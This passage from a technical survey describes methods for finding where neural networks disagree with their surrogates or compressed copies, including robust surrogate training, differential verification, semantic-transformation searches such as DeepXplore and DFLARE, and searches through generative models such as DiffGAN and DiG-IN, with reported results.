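Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on squiggles with random noise added to the pixels. The noise thickens the manifold to include the images the pixel search had reached, and accuracy under that search rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The benefit was smaller at the higher resolution, where accuracy was 88.52% with the doubled budget. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

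### Training a surrogate on its worst nearby inputs

Random noise is a crude way to prepare a model for nearby inputs. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, had already trained surrogates on the worst nearby inputs they could find. They motivate this with a surrogate that has perfect fidelity for the wrong reason. Suppose two columns of a table hold the same value in every record from one hospital. The source model uses only the second column and the surrogate uses only the first. The two models agree on all of these records, but they could disagree at another hospital, where the columns might differ.

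Their method looks for the surrogate that does best under the worst of a set of shifts. A shift δ adds the same amounts to every record, and the allowed set is

Δ = { δ : Σ |δᵢ| ≤ k and every |δᵢ| ≤ m }.

The limit is meant to allow changes to only a few columns, each by at most m. Counting the changed columns directly would make the optimisation much harder, so the set limits the total change instead. This also allows unintended shifts, such as moving 20 columns by 0.1 each when k = 2.

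Finding the worst shift for a whole dataset can be intractable. Lakkaraju and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Writing L(x) for the loss when surrogate and source model disagree at x, and E for the average over the data, their lemma is

max over δ in Δ of E[ L(x + δ) ] ≤ E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ) ].

The left side applies one shift to every record, while the right side applies the worst change for each record separately. Suppose there are two records and two possible shifts, and each shift causes a loss of 1 on a different record and 0 on the other. Either shift gives an average loss of 0.5, so the left side is 0.5. The right side is 1, because each record gets the shift that causes its loss of 1. A record's worst change always causes at least as much loss as a shared shift, so a surrogate with a low loss on the right side has an equal or lower loss on the left.

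Training alternates between searching for a change to a sampled record, within Δ, that makes the surrogate's loss large and updating the surrogate to reduce its loss on the changed record. The search treats the loss as linear in the change, so it changes the columns with the largest gradients as far as the limit allows. This is fast but can miss the true worst case, so the lemma's full guarantee doesn't apply to the trained surrogate. Surrogates made of rules have no useful gradient, so for them the search tries a random sample of changes.

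They tested the surrogates on data from a different place. One dataset covered defendants released on bail in two US states, and another covered patients in two Californian counties. The source model was a five-layer network. LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods, fit simple linear models around individual predictions, while MUSE builds a single set of rules.

| Surrogate | Bail, training state | Bail, other state | Health, training county | Health, other county |
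|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Robust, one linear model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Robust, one rule set | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Robust, several linear models | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Robust, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Across these datasets and a third one on school records, the robust surrogates lost between 0% and 7% of their fidelity in the new place, and the others lost between 12% and 23%. These percentages make the single robust models look better than they were, because their fidelity was low to begin with. In the other state, the single linear model matched the network on 59% of defendants, no better than MUSE and worse than SHAP. The robust versions with several models had the highest fidelity in the new place. In the old one, they at least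 matched the other methods, except that SHAP was 0.01 ahead of the linear version on the health data.

Training used no data from the second state or county, so preparing for artificial shifts helped with a real one. Many of the altered records were probably unrealistic, but they could still be useful because the source network produces an output for any record, and the surrogate can learn from that output.

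The method also seemed to bring the surrogates' internal structure closer to the source model's. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a linear source model on one state's bail data, built surrogates for it from the other state's data, and compared the coefficients. The distance from the source model's coefficients was 2.69 for the robust linear surrogate, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

### Proving agreement throughout a ball

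If a search of a ball finds no disagreement, a better search might still succeed. Verification can rule this out by proving that the outputs stay within a margin τ of each other at every point in the ball:

‖f(x) − s(x)‖ ≤ τ for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The obvious approach is to work out the range of each model's outputs and compare them, but this wastes most of the information. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1 as far as the ranges show, even if the models are identical. Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. Suppose that a layer computes W₁x + b₁ in one network and W₂y + b₂ in the other. The difference after the layer is

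W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference introduced by this layer. For two copies of the same network, every term is zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example of this, where tracking the difference proves the copies equal, while computing a separate range for each copy accumulates error.

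*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle. It compares a network with a pruned version, from which engineers have removed parts to reduce computation. Where the ReLU function prevents an exact calculation, VeryDiff uses a safe overestimate. If the resulting bound is too loose, it splits the input region and tries again. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved close agreement in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62, probably because it includes adversarial search. Testers may therefore want both kinds of tool.

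Tracking the difference between two networks' outputs did not help Teuber and colleagues prove that the networks always make the same decision. Two networks can have very similar outputs and still decide differently when the top two options are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that the networks agree wherever the original network is sufficiently confident. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, their tool VeryDiff proved this in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. These proofs covered regions in which several input variables vary, not just tiny balls around data points.

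VeryDiff's advantage shrinks as the two sets of weights grow apart, and it needs networks whose layers it can pair up. Most interpretable surrogates don't qualify, but a circuit shares its weights with the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement throughout the ball. They compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on sampled inputs:

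| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the ball | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, proved | Mean time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proved circuits hold in every case by construction and need at most about three more components on average, but sampling takes less than a second.

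Hadad and colleagues also let the excluded parts of the network take any values they could reach over a region of inputs. Among circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their average, only 33% to 63% stayed within the margin. The language-model circuits had the same weakness, since the corrupted input influenced the answer.

Unrealistic inputs in a ball are less of a problem for a proof than for a search, because a proof covers every input in the ball, including all the realistic ones. If the verifier returns a counterexample, someone still has to judge whether that input could occur. Even a proof doesn't cover realistic inputs far outside the ball, such as the shifted line and the rotated photograph. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier criticism that balls around data points are not necessarily meaningful specifications. One alternative is to verify over a region learned from data.

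Network size is the main practical limit. Proving close agreement between two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, and they used small networks that are standard in verification research. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes reusing parts of a network's proof to verify its compressed version with less computation. This worked better when compression had rounded the weights than when it had removed some, but overall speed was still unsatisfactory. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers large models, but its method checks whether two implementations compute exactly the same function. That is useful for checking a software rewrite, but an interpretable surrogate would fail the test because it only approximates the network.

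## How do meaning-preserving changes expose disagreements?

A perturbation budget limits the size of a change regardless of its meaning, but a tester can instead limit the kind of change. A semantic transformation, such as dimming the light in a photograph or rewording a sentence, alters an input in a way that people expect to preserve its meaning. The tester lists the permitted transformations, and the acceptable set R contains every input the search can reach by applying them to real inputs. Darkening a photograph may change every pixel by a large amount and still produce an image that a camera could take.

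### Testing without an answer key

Checking a model on altered inputs normally requires someone to work out the right answer for each one. Differential testing avoids this by giving the same input to two programs that should behave alike and treating any difference between their outputs as a finding. In testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester the correct output, and *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls differential testing a "pseudo-oracle". Engineers have used the technique on C compilers and PDF viewers, and a disagreement search applies it to a source network and its surrogate.

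If a question has only one right answer and two programs answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be, but the difference doesn't show which. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared three networks at a time and labelled inputs for retraining with the majority's answer, on the assumption that it was more likely to be correct. This method needs at least three models, because two models that disagree have no majority.

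Agreement proves less than disagreement, because two models that make the same mistake still agree. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes were unlikely in networks built and trained independently. Their reasoning doesn't apply to a surrogate, which is fitted to its network or built from the network's parts and ought to copy its mistakes.

A surrogate is meant to match its network even where the network is wrong, so it is more useful to check which model's output changed than which output is correct. Suppose both models recognise a stop sign, and the image is then darkened. If only the surrogate's answer changes, the surrogate is sensitive to a change that doesn't affect the network's answer. If only the network's answer changes, the network has a weakness that an analyst studying the surrogate would miss.

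### Lighting, rectangles and dirt

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, starts from a real input that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network at random and changes the input to lower that network's probability for c while keeping the others' high. With networks A, B and C, and C as the one picked, it maximises

A_c(x) + B_c(x) − λ₁ · C_c(x) + λ₂ · n(x),

where A_c(x) is the probability that A gives to class c, and n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test input has yet activated. With only a source network and a surrogate, the first three terms reduce to one model's probability for c minus λ₁ times the other's.

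The neuron term is meant to make the findings more varied. In one run on handwritten digits, adding it reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but raised a diversity score from 238 to 283. The score was the average distance between the new images and their originals, so part of the increase may reflect larger changes to the images.

Nothing in the objective rewards realism. Pei and colleagues instead edit the gradient before each step so that it makes only permitted changes:

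- For lighting, every pixel goes up or down by the same amount.
- For an obstructed camera, only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, and the search chooses where to put it.
- For dirt on the lens, the pixels in several tiny squares can change, but only by getting darker.

For Android malware detectors, the search could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because removing an entry might have stopped the app from working.

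Starting from 2,000 images and changing only the lighting, DeepXplore found 1,969 to 1,996 disagreements for each of three photograph classifiers and 1,720 to 1,930 for each of three steering networks. In one example, slightly darkening a picture of the road made a network steer right, towards the guardrail, instead of left.

The method works poorly when two models are nearly identical. It found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, but needed about 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images.

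### Searching near the decision boundary

Nearly identical models are common because engineers compress networks to run on phones. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits. The quantised network has almost the same decision boundaries as the original, so the two disagree only in the thin strips between those boundaries.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for these strips by looking for inputs on which a model's top two class scores are nearly equal. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of a real image, favours those with the smallest gap between the two scores, mixes their pixels, adds random changes and repeats. An L-infinity limit on the noise keeps the copies close to the real image but doesn't make them realistic in any other way.

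After quantisation cut every weight from 32 bits to 16, DiffChaser found a disagreement from all 100 starting images for each of three networks. DeepXplore, given the same two minutes per image, succeeded on 1% to 21%. DiffChaser also found disagreements when only the software format changed, without quantisation, succeeding on 4% to 18% of starting images for Google's TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% for Apple's CoreML. Xie and colleagues suggest that small differences in implementation or numerical precision cause these disagreements.

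A search near the boundary therefore tends to find disagreements that may mean little. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, their decisions differ but the KL divergence is only about 0.0008. Anyone using this method on a surrogate should report the size of the disagreement as well as the changed label.

The same pattern appears without a search. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared original and quantised networks on images that other researchers had already altered, using 16 kinds of change for digits and 19 for small photographs, including rotation and scaling. These alterations raised the percentage of disagreements by up to 5.28%. The networks tended to disagree where the top two probabilities were close. Retraining on the disagreements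 did not reduce their total number, because it introduced new ones.

### DFLARE and the compressed copy

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, describe a faster search called DFLARE. It needs only the two models' output probabilities, and it has six ways of changing an image, or mutation operators. One sets random pixels to arbitrary values, two add Gaussian or multiplicative noise, and three blur the image with an average, Gaussian or median filter. The search works as follows:

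1. Apply one operator to the best image so far, which at the start is the real one.
2. If the two models now choose different labels, stop and return the image.
3. Otherwise, score the image by D/0.001 + O. Here D is the gap between the two models' probabilities for their shared top label, and O is 1 if this pair of outputs is unlike any seen before and 0 if it is not.
4. Keep the new image if its score is at least as high as the old one's.
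5. Choose the next operator and repeat, for up to 180 seconds.

To choose an operator, DFLARE ranks all six by how often each has raised the score when used, then proposes one at random. It always accepts an operator that ranks at least as high as the last one. It accepts one ranked k places lower with probability (5/6)ᵏ, which is about 58% for a drop of three places. If it rejects the proposal, it draws again. This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which favours higher-ranked operators but still sometimes picks lower-ranked ones.

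Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of an image classifier and a copy compressed by quantisation, pruning or distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one). They used 500 starting images per pair and repeated each experiment five times. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, in 0.518 seconds and about 25 attempts on average. The slowest pair took 3.7 seconds. DiffChaser averaged 52 seconds and succeeded on only 12% to 21% of starting images for the three largest networks.

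The choice of operator contributed little to this. When Tian and colleagues picked operators purely at random, the search still always succeeded and took only 9% longer on average. Removing O, the reward for new outputs, lowered the average success rate to about 83%.

The search had a 100% success rate even for three copies that disagreed with their originals on only 5 to 62 of 10,000 ordinary test images. As with the concentric spheres, two models can agree almost everywhere and still have a disagreement within reach of every starting point. Search time may be more informative than success rate. Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights and found that the search got faster as they altered more. They also made 13 pruned copies of one network, with accuracies between 86.24% and 86.37%. Despite these similar accuracies, disagreements took much longer to find for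 the copy with its last convolutional layer pruned than for the copy with its first layer pruned.

Compressed copies of a network closely resemble surrogates. In both cases, people derive a simpler model from a network, judge it by its average performance on data, and then want to know where it differs from the original. Distillation is especially close to extracting a decision tree, since both fit a new model to a network's outputs.

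But engineers compress a network to save memory or time, and nobody needs to understand the result. The compressed copy also replaces the original, so its errors reach users directly, whereas a surrogate's errors mislead the people studying the network. And most compressed copies imitate the original far more accurately than today's interpretable surrogates do. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built differs from its network so often that the disagreements are unlikely to lie only in thin strips near a boundary. Disagreements with such a surrogate are trivial to find, so a search is useful only if it finds large or important ones.

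### Rewording text

For text, the usual transformations are paraphrases, synonyms and changes of format, such as writing a list as a sentence. Researchers mostly use them in metamorphic testing, where they give one model two versions of an input and check that the outputs are related as expected. For example, if the rewording preserves the meaning, the answer should stay the same.

*LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool for this and reports 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The expected relation failed in 18% of tests on average. People checked 937 of these failures by hand. The share of false positives, where the model had made no error, ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the task and the transformation.

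Some false positives arise because the transformation changed the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of the same experiments, gives misspellings and paraphrases as examples. Others arise because two differently worded answers are both acceptable. In question answering, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) traced 31% of the false positives to the similarity score that compared the answers. The range of 0% to 70% therefore overstates how often meaning changed among the failures that people checked, and it excludes the tests that passed. Rerunning the tests did not separate real failures from false ones, since 21% of the real ones and 23% of the false ones recurred in all ten runs.

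These false positives are less of a problem when the test compares a surrogate with its network. Suppose a synonym tool turns "the patient is in a critical condition" into "the patient is in an important condition". A metamorphic test would wrongly treat a changed answer as an error. A differential test gives the new sentence to both models and checks whether their outputs match, even if the meaning has changed. Comparing their next-token probabilities also removes the need to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The altered text still has to be something a user might write, which is doubtful for "important condition".

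### Valid ranges and long chains

Every transformation is realistic only within a range, and the range depends on where people will use the network. These examples are illustrative:

| Change | Realistic while | Unrealistic or misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | A camera could take the picture | The image is almost entirely black |
| Covering part of an image | The patch is small | It hides the object in question |
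| Rotation | A person might hold the camera at that angle | A 6 turns into a 9 |
| Blur | The object is still recognisable | Two classes look the same |
| Adding permissions to an app | The app still works | No developer would request that combination |
| Synonyms | The new word fits the context | "Critical condition" becomes "important condition" |
| Date format | Readers share the convention | "10 March" becomes "10/3", which Americans read as 3 October |

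Even when a tool limits each change, many changes together can make an input unrealistic. DeepXplore's lighting rule darkens every pixel by the same amount, but repeated steps can darken an image until little is visible. DFLARE applies each operator to the result of earlier ones and, apart from keeping pixel values valid, sets no limit on the total change. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, adding independent noise of equal strength 25 times gives noise five times as strong as adding it once. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that DFLARE's images might not resemble real data, but reply that each operator imitates something that happens to real cameras. That argument supports applying one operator much better than it supports applying a long chain of them.

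One solution is to apply each transformation once, to the original input, and search only over the settings. If the tester allows whole-number brightness shifts from −30 to 30 and rotations from −10 to 10 degrees, each photograph has 61 × 21 = 1,281 versions. A computer can test all of them, so the result doesn't depend on how well an optimiser performs. Someone still has to check the combinations, since a photograph that is acceptable when either darkened or blurred may be unrecognisable after both changes.

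Even with well-chosen ranges, a search only tries the kinds of change that someone has listed. DFLARE's six operators all add noise or blur, so none is designed to shift a line sideways or put snow on a road. Each new kind of data also needs its own list. For speech recognition, Tian and colleagues replaced the image operators with changes to speed, pitch, timing and volume. *DiverGet* (2022) used transformations specific to hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, and found more disagreements on them than DiffChaser did. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) instead produces test images with a generative model, so nobody has to list every change in advance.

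## How does a search through a generative model work?

Kindermans and Staats could keep their search on the manifold because a program drew each squiggle from a list of numbers. Nobody has such a program for photographs, but a generative model can approximate one. It is trained on real examples to turn a list of numbers z, the latent code, into new examples that resemble them. A tester can then search over z instead of the input itself, so the generative model produces every candidate.

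If G(z) is the input that the generator produces from z, the search solves

maximise D(f(G(z)), s(G(z))) over z in Z,

where Z is the set of allowed codes. The acceptable set R is everything the generator produces from those codes. A change to z can alter an object's pose, its lighting and its background all at once.

At each step the tester decodes z, runs both models on the result, and changes z to raise the disagreement. If the generator and both models are differentiable, the tester can compute the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the pixels and pass it back through the generator to find how z should change. This removes any change to the image that a small change in z cannot produce. With a code of 100 numbers and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the image can change in at most 100 independent directions, instead of 3,072. If the surrogate is a decision tree, which is not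 differentiable, the tester has to try many codes and keep the one that produces the most disagreement.

A generative model can also be used to score inputs instead of producing them. The search then solves

maximise D(f(x), s(x)) + λ · log p(x) over all x,

where p(x) is the probability density that the generative model assigns to x. This is the penalised search from earlier, with −log p(x) as the measure of unrealism. It still moves through pixels, so it can reach images that the generator would never produce, whereas a latent search can find only what the generator is able to draw.

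### A likelihood penalty in input space

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, added a term of this kind to DeepXplore, which searches for disagreements between several networks. Before adding it, they tested DeepXplore on handwritten digits. More than 90% of its images were invalid when it covered part of the image with a rectangle, but less than 1% were invalid when it darkened tiny squares, perhaps because most of the background is already black.

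Their generative model was a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent codes, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the current image x and draw one code from the resulting distribution.
2. Decode that code into a mean and a spread for the pixels, and compute how probable x is under them. This is the reconstruction probability.
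3. Add λ times this probability to DeepXplore's objective, and compute the gradient with respect to x.
4. Apply any restriction on the permitted changes, and take a step.
5. If the networks now disagree and the reconstruction probability is at least α, keep the image. Otherwise repeat, for up to 30 steps.

The penalty guides the search towards probable images, and the threshold α rejects any result that is still too improbable. To set α, Dola and colleagues chose the value that best separated the images the VAE had learned from those in an unrelated dataset. The unrelated images were pictures of clothing for the handwritten digits, and small photographs of animals and vehicles for the photographed house numbers. Both kinds of error stayed below 2% for the handwritten digits and below 7% for the house numbers. But a slightly distorted digit is much harder to tell from a valid one than a picture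 of a shirt is.

They tested four classifiers on each dataset, with 200 starting images per classifier, and compared the results with those of ordinary DeepXplore, whose images had to pass the same threshold. The VAE term produced 5.6 times as many valid images for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The larger ratio comes mostly from three of the digit classifiers, for which ordinary DeepXplore found one to three valid images, compared with 29 to 56 with the VAE term. For the fourth, the number rose from 29 to 52. With the VAE term, the average time to find a valid image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

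However, the VAE that guided the search also checked whether the results were valid. Dola and colleagues used a second generative model, PixelCNN++, to check images from existing tools. For a tool called DLFuzz, the VAE rejected 36% to 46% of the images made for three of the digit classifiers and less than 1% of those made for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. So an image is "valid" in this sense if a particular model assigns it a high probability. These models can also make large errors. A VAE trained on the small photographs can assign higher densities to house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Dola and colleagues chose their datasets to avoid this problem.

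### Evolving latent codes

Aghababaeyan and colleagues built DiffGAN, which searches the codes directly and needs only the outputs of the two models. Its generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also contains a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. For each dataset, the researchers trained a GAN on the test images and five altered versions of each, and used it for every pair of models.

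The search imitates evolution:

1. Draw 100 random codes, each made of 100 numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Decode each code, run both classifiers on the image, and save the image if their labels differ.
3. Score each code for the disagreement it causes and for how different its image is from those already saved.
4. Mix pairs of codes and add random changes to produce new ones, then keep the codes with the best combinations of the two scores.
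5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out, then filter out images that look invalid.

The disagreement score is the straight-line distance between the two lists of class probabilities, plus 1 if the top labels differ. The distance is always less than 1 when the top labels match, so inputs on which the labels differ always score higher than inputs on which they match. That is reasonable for choosing between two classifiers, but it may not be for testing a surrogate. If the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.42. If the network gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the surrogate gives 0.49 and 0.51, the score is 1.03, although the probabilities differ much less. A tester who cares about differences in confidence could leave out the extra 1.

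The diversity score keeps the search from finding the same disagreement thousands of times. In a one-hour test on a pair of photograph classifiers, searching for disagreement alone produced 109,146 images with a measured variety of 739. Using both scores produced about a quarter fewer images (80,700) but more than tripled the variety, to 2,397. Searching for diversity alone gave slightly more variety (2,656) but only 14,538 disagreements.

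The main experiment used eight pairs of classifiers, four for handwritten digits (MNIST) and four for small photographs (CIFAR-10). The classifiers in each pair differed mainly in one respect, and their accuracies were within 3.68 percentage points of each other. The baseline was DRfuzz, which repeatedly alters real images and uses a GAN's discriminator to reject invalid results. These are the average numbers of disagreements over three runs of three hours each:

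| Dataset | Main difference within the pair | Disagreements on 10,000 test images | DRfuzz | DiffGAN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Architecture | 82 | 4,563 | 10,518 | 2.3 |
| MNIST | Training data | 95 | 4,773 | 7,089 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | Optimiser | 268 | 10,198 | 15,543 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | Training settings | 112 | 3,596 | 13,388 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Architecture | 1,993 | 63,663 | 198,807 | 3.1 |
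| CIFAR-10 | Training data | 618 | 19,821 | 165,041 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimiser | 959 | 33,396 | 213,774 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Training settings | 1,750 | 63,154 | 227,665 | 3.6 |

DiffGAN found more disagreements for every pair of models, but its advantage varied widely. Models that disagree on fewer than 1% of test images can still yield thousands of disagreements in a few hours, so the count depends heavily on how long the search runs and is not an estimate of how often the two models would disagree in use.

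Some generated images were unrealistic, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the discriminator to reject those that looked artificial. They also rejected any image with a structural similarity below 40% to its closest real counterpart. Three people then judged random samples from two-hour runs on six of the pairs. They rated 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's digits and 71% to 78% of its photographs as valid. For DRfuzz, the ranges were 75% to 82% for digits and 58% to 67% for photographs. Invalid digits included blends of two numerals and shapes that were not numerals. The similarity filter can also reject a realistic image because the dataset contains nothing like it.

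The disagreements helped predict which classifier was right. For the four MNIST pairs, Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on images where exactly one of the two classifiers was right. Given a new image of this kind, it picked the right classifier 79% to 87% of the time when trained on DiffGAN's images and 70% to 78% when trained on DRfuzz's. An analyst might be able to use a predictor trained on both agreements and disagreements to identify inputs where a surrogate is likely to disagree with its network, though all the test images in this experiment were synthetic.

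### Steering a diffusion model

A GAN trained on one small dataset can generate only the kinds of images that dataset contains. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) instead searched through Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the text prompt.

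They used a version of this process with no randomness after the start, so the inputs fully determine the image. The inputs are the initial noise, the vectors that encode the prompt, and the vectors that encode an empty prompt, which the model uses for comparison. Both sets of vectors can take different values at each step. These inputs serve as z.

For two classifiers f and g and a chosen class y, the search solves

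maximise p_f(y | G(z)) − p_g(y | G(z)) over z,

where p_f(y | x) is the probability that f gives to class y for image x. The result should be an image that f confidently puts in class y and g does not. The search has five steps:

1. Start from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by the name of the class.
2. Generate an image in 25 denoising steps.
3. Cut out 16 random crops of the image, add noise to each, and average the objective over them.
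4. Pass the gradient back through the whole denoising process, and adjust the initial noise and the two sets of vectors.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

The crops reduce the risk of an adversarial perturbation, because such a perturbation may work at one exact position but fail when the image is cropped and noisy. Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model already made meaningful changes more likely and that the crops helped further.

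The first comparison was between a standard image network and a robust version of it that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small perturbations. Raising the robust version's confidence while lowering the standard one's produced images in which objects kept their original shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The standard network gave these images zero confidence. Reversing the search produced richer textures and changed the shapes considerably. These results support earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape.

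They then compared a ConvNeXt, a network trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs, with a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image. The searches for images that only CLIP would put in a class exposed a common pattern in its errors. Augustin and colleagues also looked for similar real images in LAION-5B, a large public collection:

| CLIP's label | What the generated image showed | What the real images added |
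|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many had the same error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many had the same error |
| Waffle iron | Waffles without an iron | Some also misled the ConvNeXt |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Only a few fitted the description |

CLIP seems to respond to parts of a class name even when the image doesn't show the object that the full name describes. The bridge error also appeared in ordinary test data, where CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When Augustin and colleagues replaced the ConvNeXt with a different network, the search found much the same errors, so the errors probably come from CLIP rather than the network it was compared with.

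A search can also find a disagreement in which both models are wrong. The ConvNeXt labeled an empty wine glass "goblet", while a vision transformer, another type of image network, labeled it "red wine". Augustin and colleagues consider neither label correct.

The evidence on classifier disagreement consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often the search succeeds or how common each error is. A user study measured realism for a related task, in which the same framework edits a real photograph until a classifier assigns it to another class. Participants rated 76.0% of the edited images as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier method. The figure may be different for images optimised to make two classifiers disagree.

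### Students and teachers

The classifiers in these experiments were trained separately or in different ways, and neither model in a pair was meant to reproduce the other. A source network and its surrogate are more like the large network and its small copy in distillation, which researchers call the teacher and the student. Zaheer, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Guided Training*, used a generative model to find inputs on which the student has not yet learned to match the teacher. Their aim was

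maximise ℓ(h(x), f(x)) over all x with p(x) ≥ λ,

where h is the teacher, f the student, ℓ a measure of the mismatch between them, and λ a minimum density. They did not compute p(x). They encoded a real training example as a code z and moved that code in one of two ways:

- In the random version, they added Gaussian noise to z and decoded the result.
- In the gradient version, they took a few steps that increased the mismatch between teacher and student, and then decoded.

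The student then trained on the new example, with the teacher's output as the target. The generator stayed fixed, because a generator retrained to produce disagreements can drift away from real data.

The student should match the teacher even if changing the latent vector z turns a cat into a dog, so Zaheer and colleagues could search a large region around each example, as long as the generator's outputs stayed realistic.

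For images, the generator was BigBiGAN, trained on the whole of ImageNet without labels. The teacher was an EfficientNet-B3 and the student a much smaller MobileNetV3. The datasets were "long-tailed", meaning that some classes had many training images and others very few. These are the accuracies on test sets that gave every class equal weight:

| Training | ImageNet-LT (objects) | SUN-LT (scenes) |
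|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 35.5% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.2% | 42.2% |
| With random codes | 53.2% | 44.3% |
| With gradient-guided codes | 53.3% | 44.7% |
| Teacher | 79.2% | 65.3% |

Random noise achieved almost all of the improvement. Zaheer and colleagues concluded that the latent space mattered more than the form of search, and used only random codes after that. Gradients may still help a tester who needs to find the largest disagreements, even though a student may learn as much from ordinary ones. The gain was smaller on scenes, where the generator's training data matched the task less well.

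The method also worked on text. Zaheer and colleagues used BART, a language model with an encoder and a decoder, to generate new passages from noisy codes. With only 2,500 labelled reviews, accuracy at predicting Amazon ratings rose from 60.2% under ordinary distillation to 64.6%. The experiment did not need gradients, which are harder to use with text because words are discrete.

Their theory gives a reason to work with codes. Suppose we know only that a task's right answer changes smoothly with the input. The bound on the gap between performance on n training examples and performance on new ones then includes a term that shrinks like n^(−1/D), where D is the number of input dimensions. Halving that term takes 2^D times as many examples. If a generator can describe the same inputs with d numbers, d replaces D. Halving the term then takes 1,024 times as many examples when d is 10, and about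 10³⁰ times as many when d is 100.

The bound for generated examples has another term, the distance between the generated distribution and the real one. Generating more examples does not reduce this distance. If the generator is poor, close agreement between a surrogate and the network on a million generated inputs may therefore be weak evidence that they agree on real inputs.

The student in the image experiments has about 4 million parameters and is no easier to interpret than its teacher. Zaheer and colleagues also measured the student's accuracy rather than how closely it matched the teacher. None of the experiments with these four methods used an interpretable surrogate.

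The methods could still be adapted. DiffGAN's search would work with a decision tree because it needs only outputs, though the score would have to change if the tree outputs only labels. A circuit or a replacement model for an image network would allow gradients, so a search like DiG-IN's could be used. If the surrogate has been trained on disagreements from a generator, a later search through the same generator is a weak test. A different generator or fresh real data would be better.

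### Where the generator limits the search

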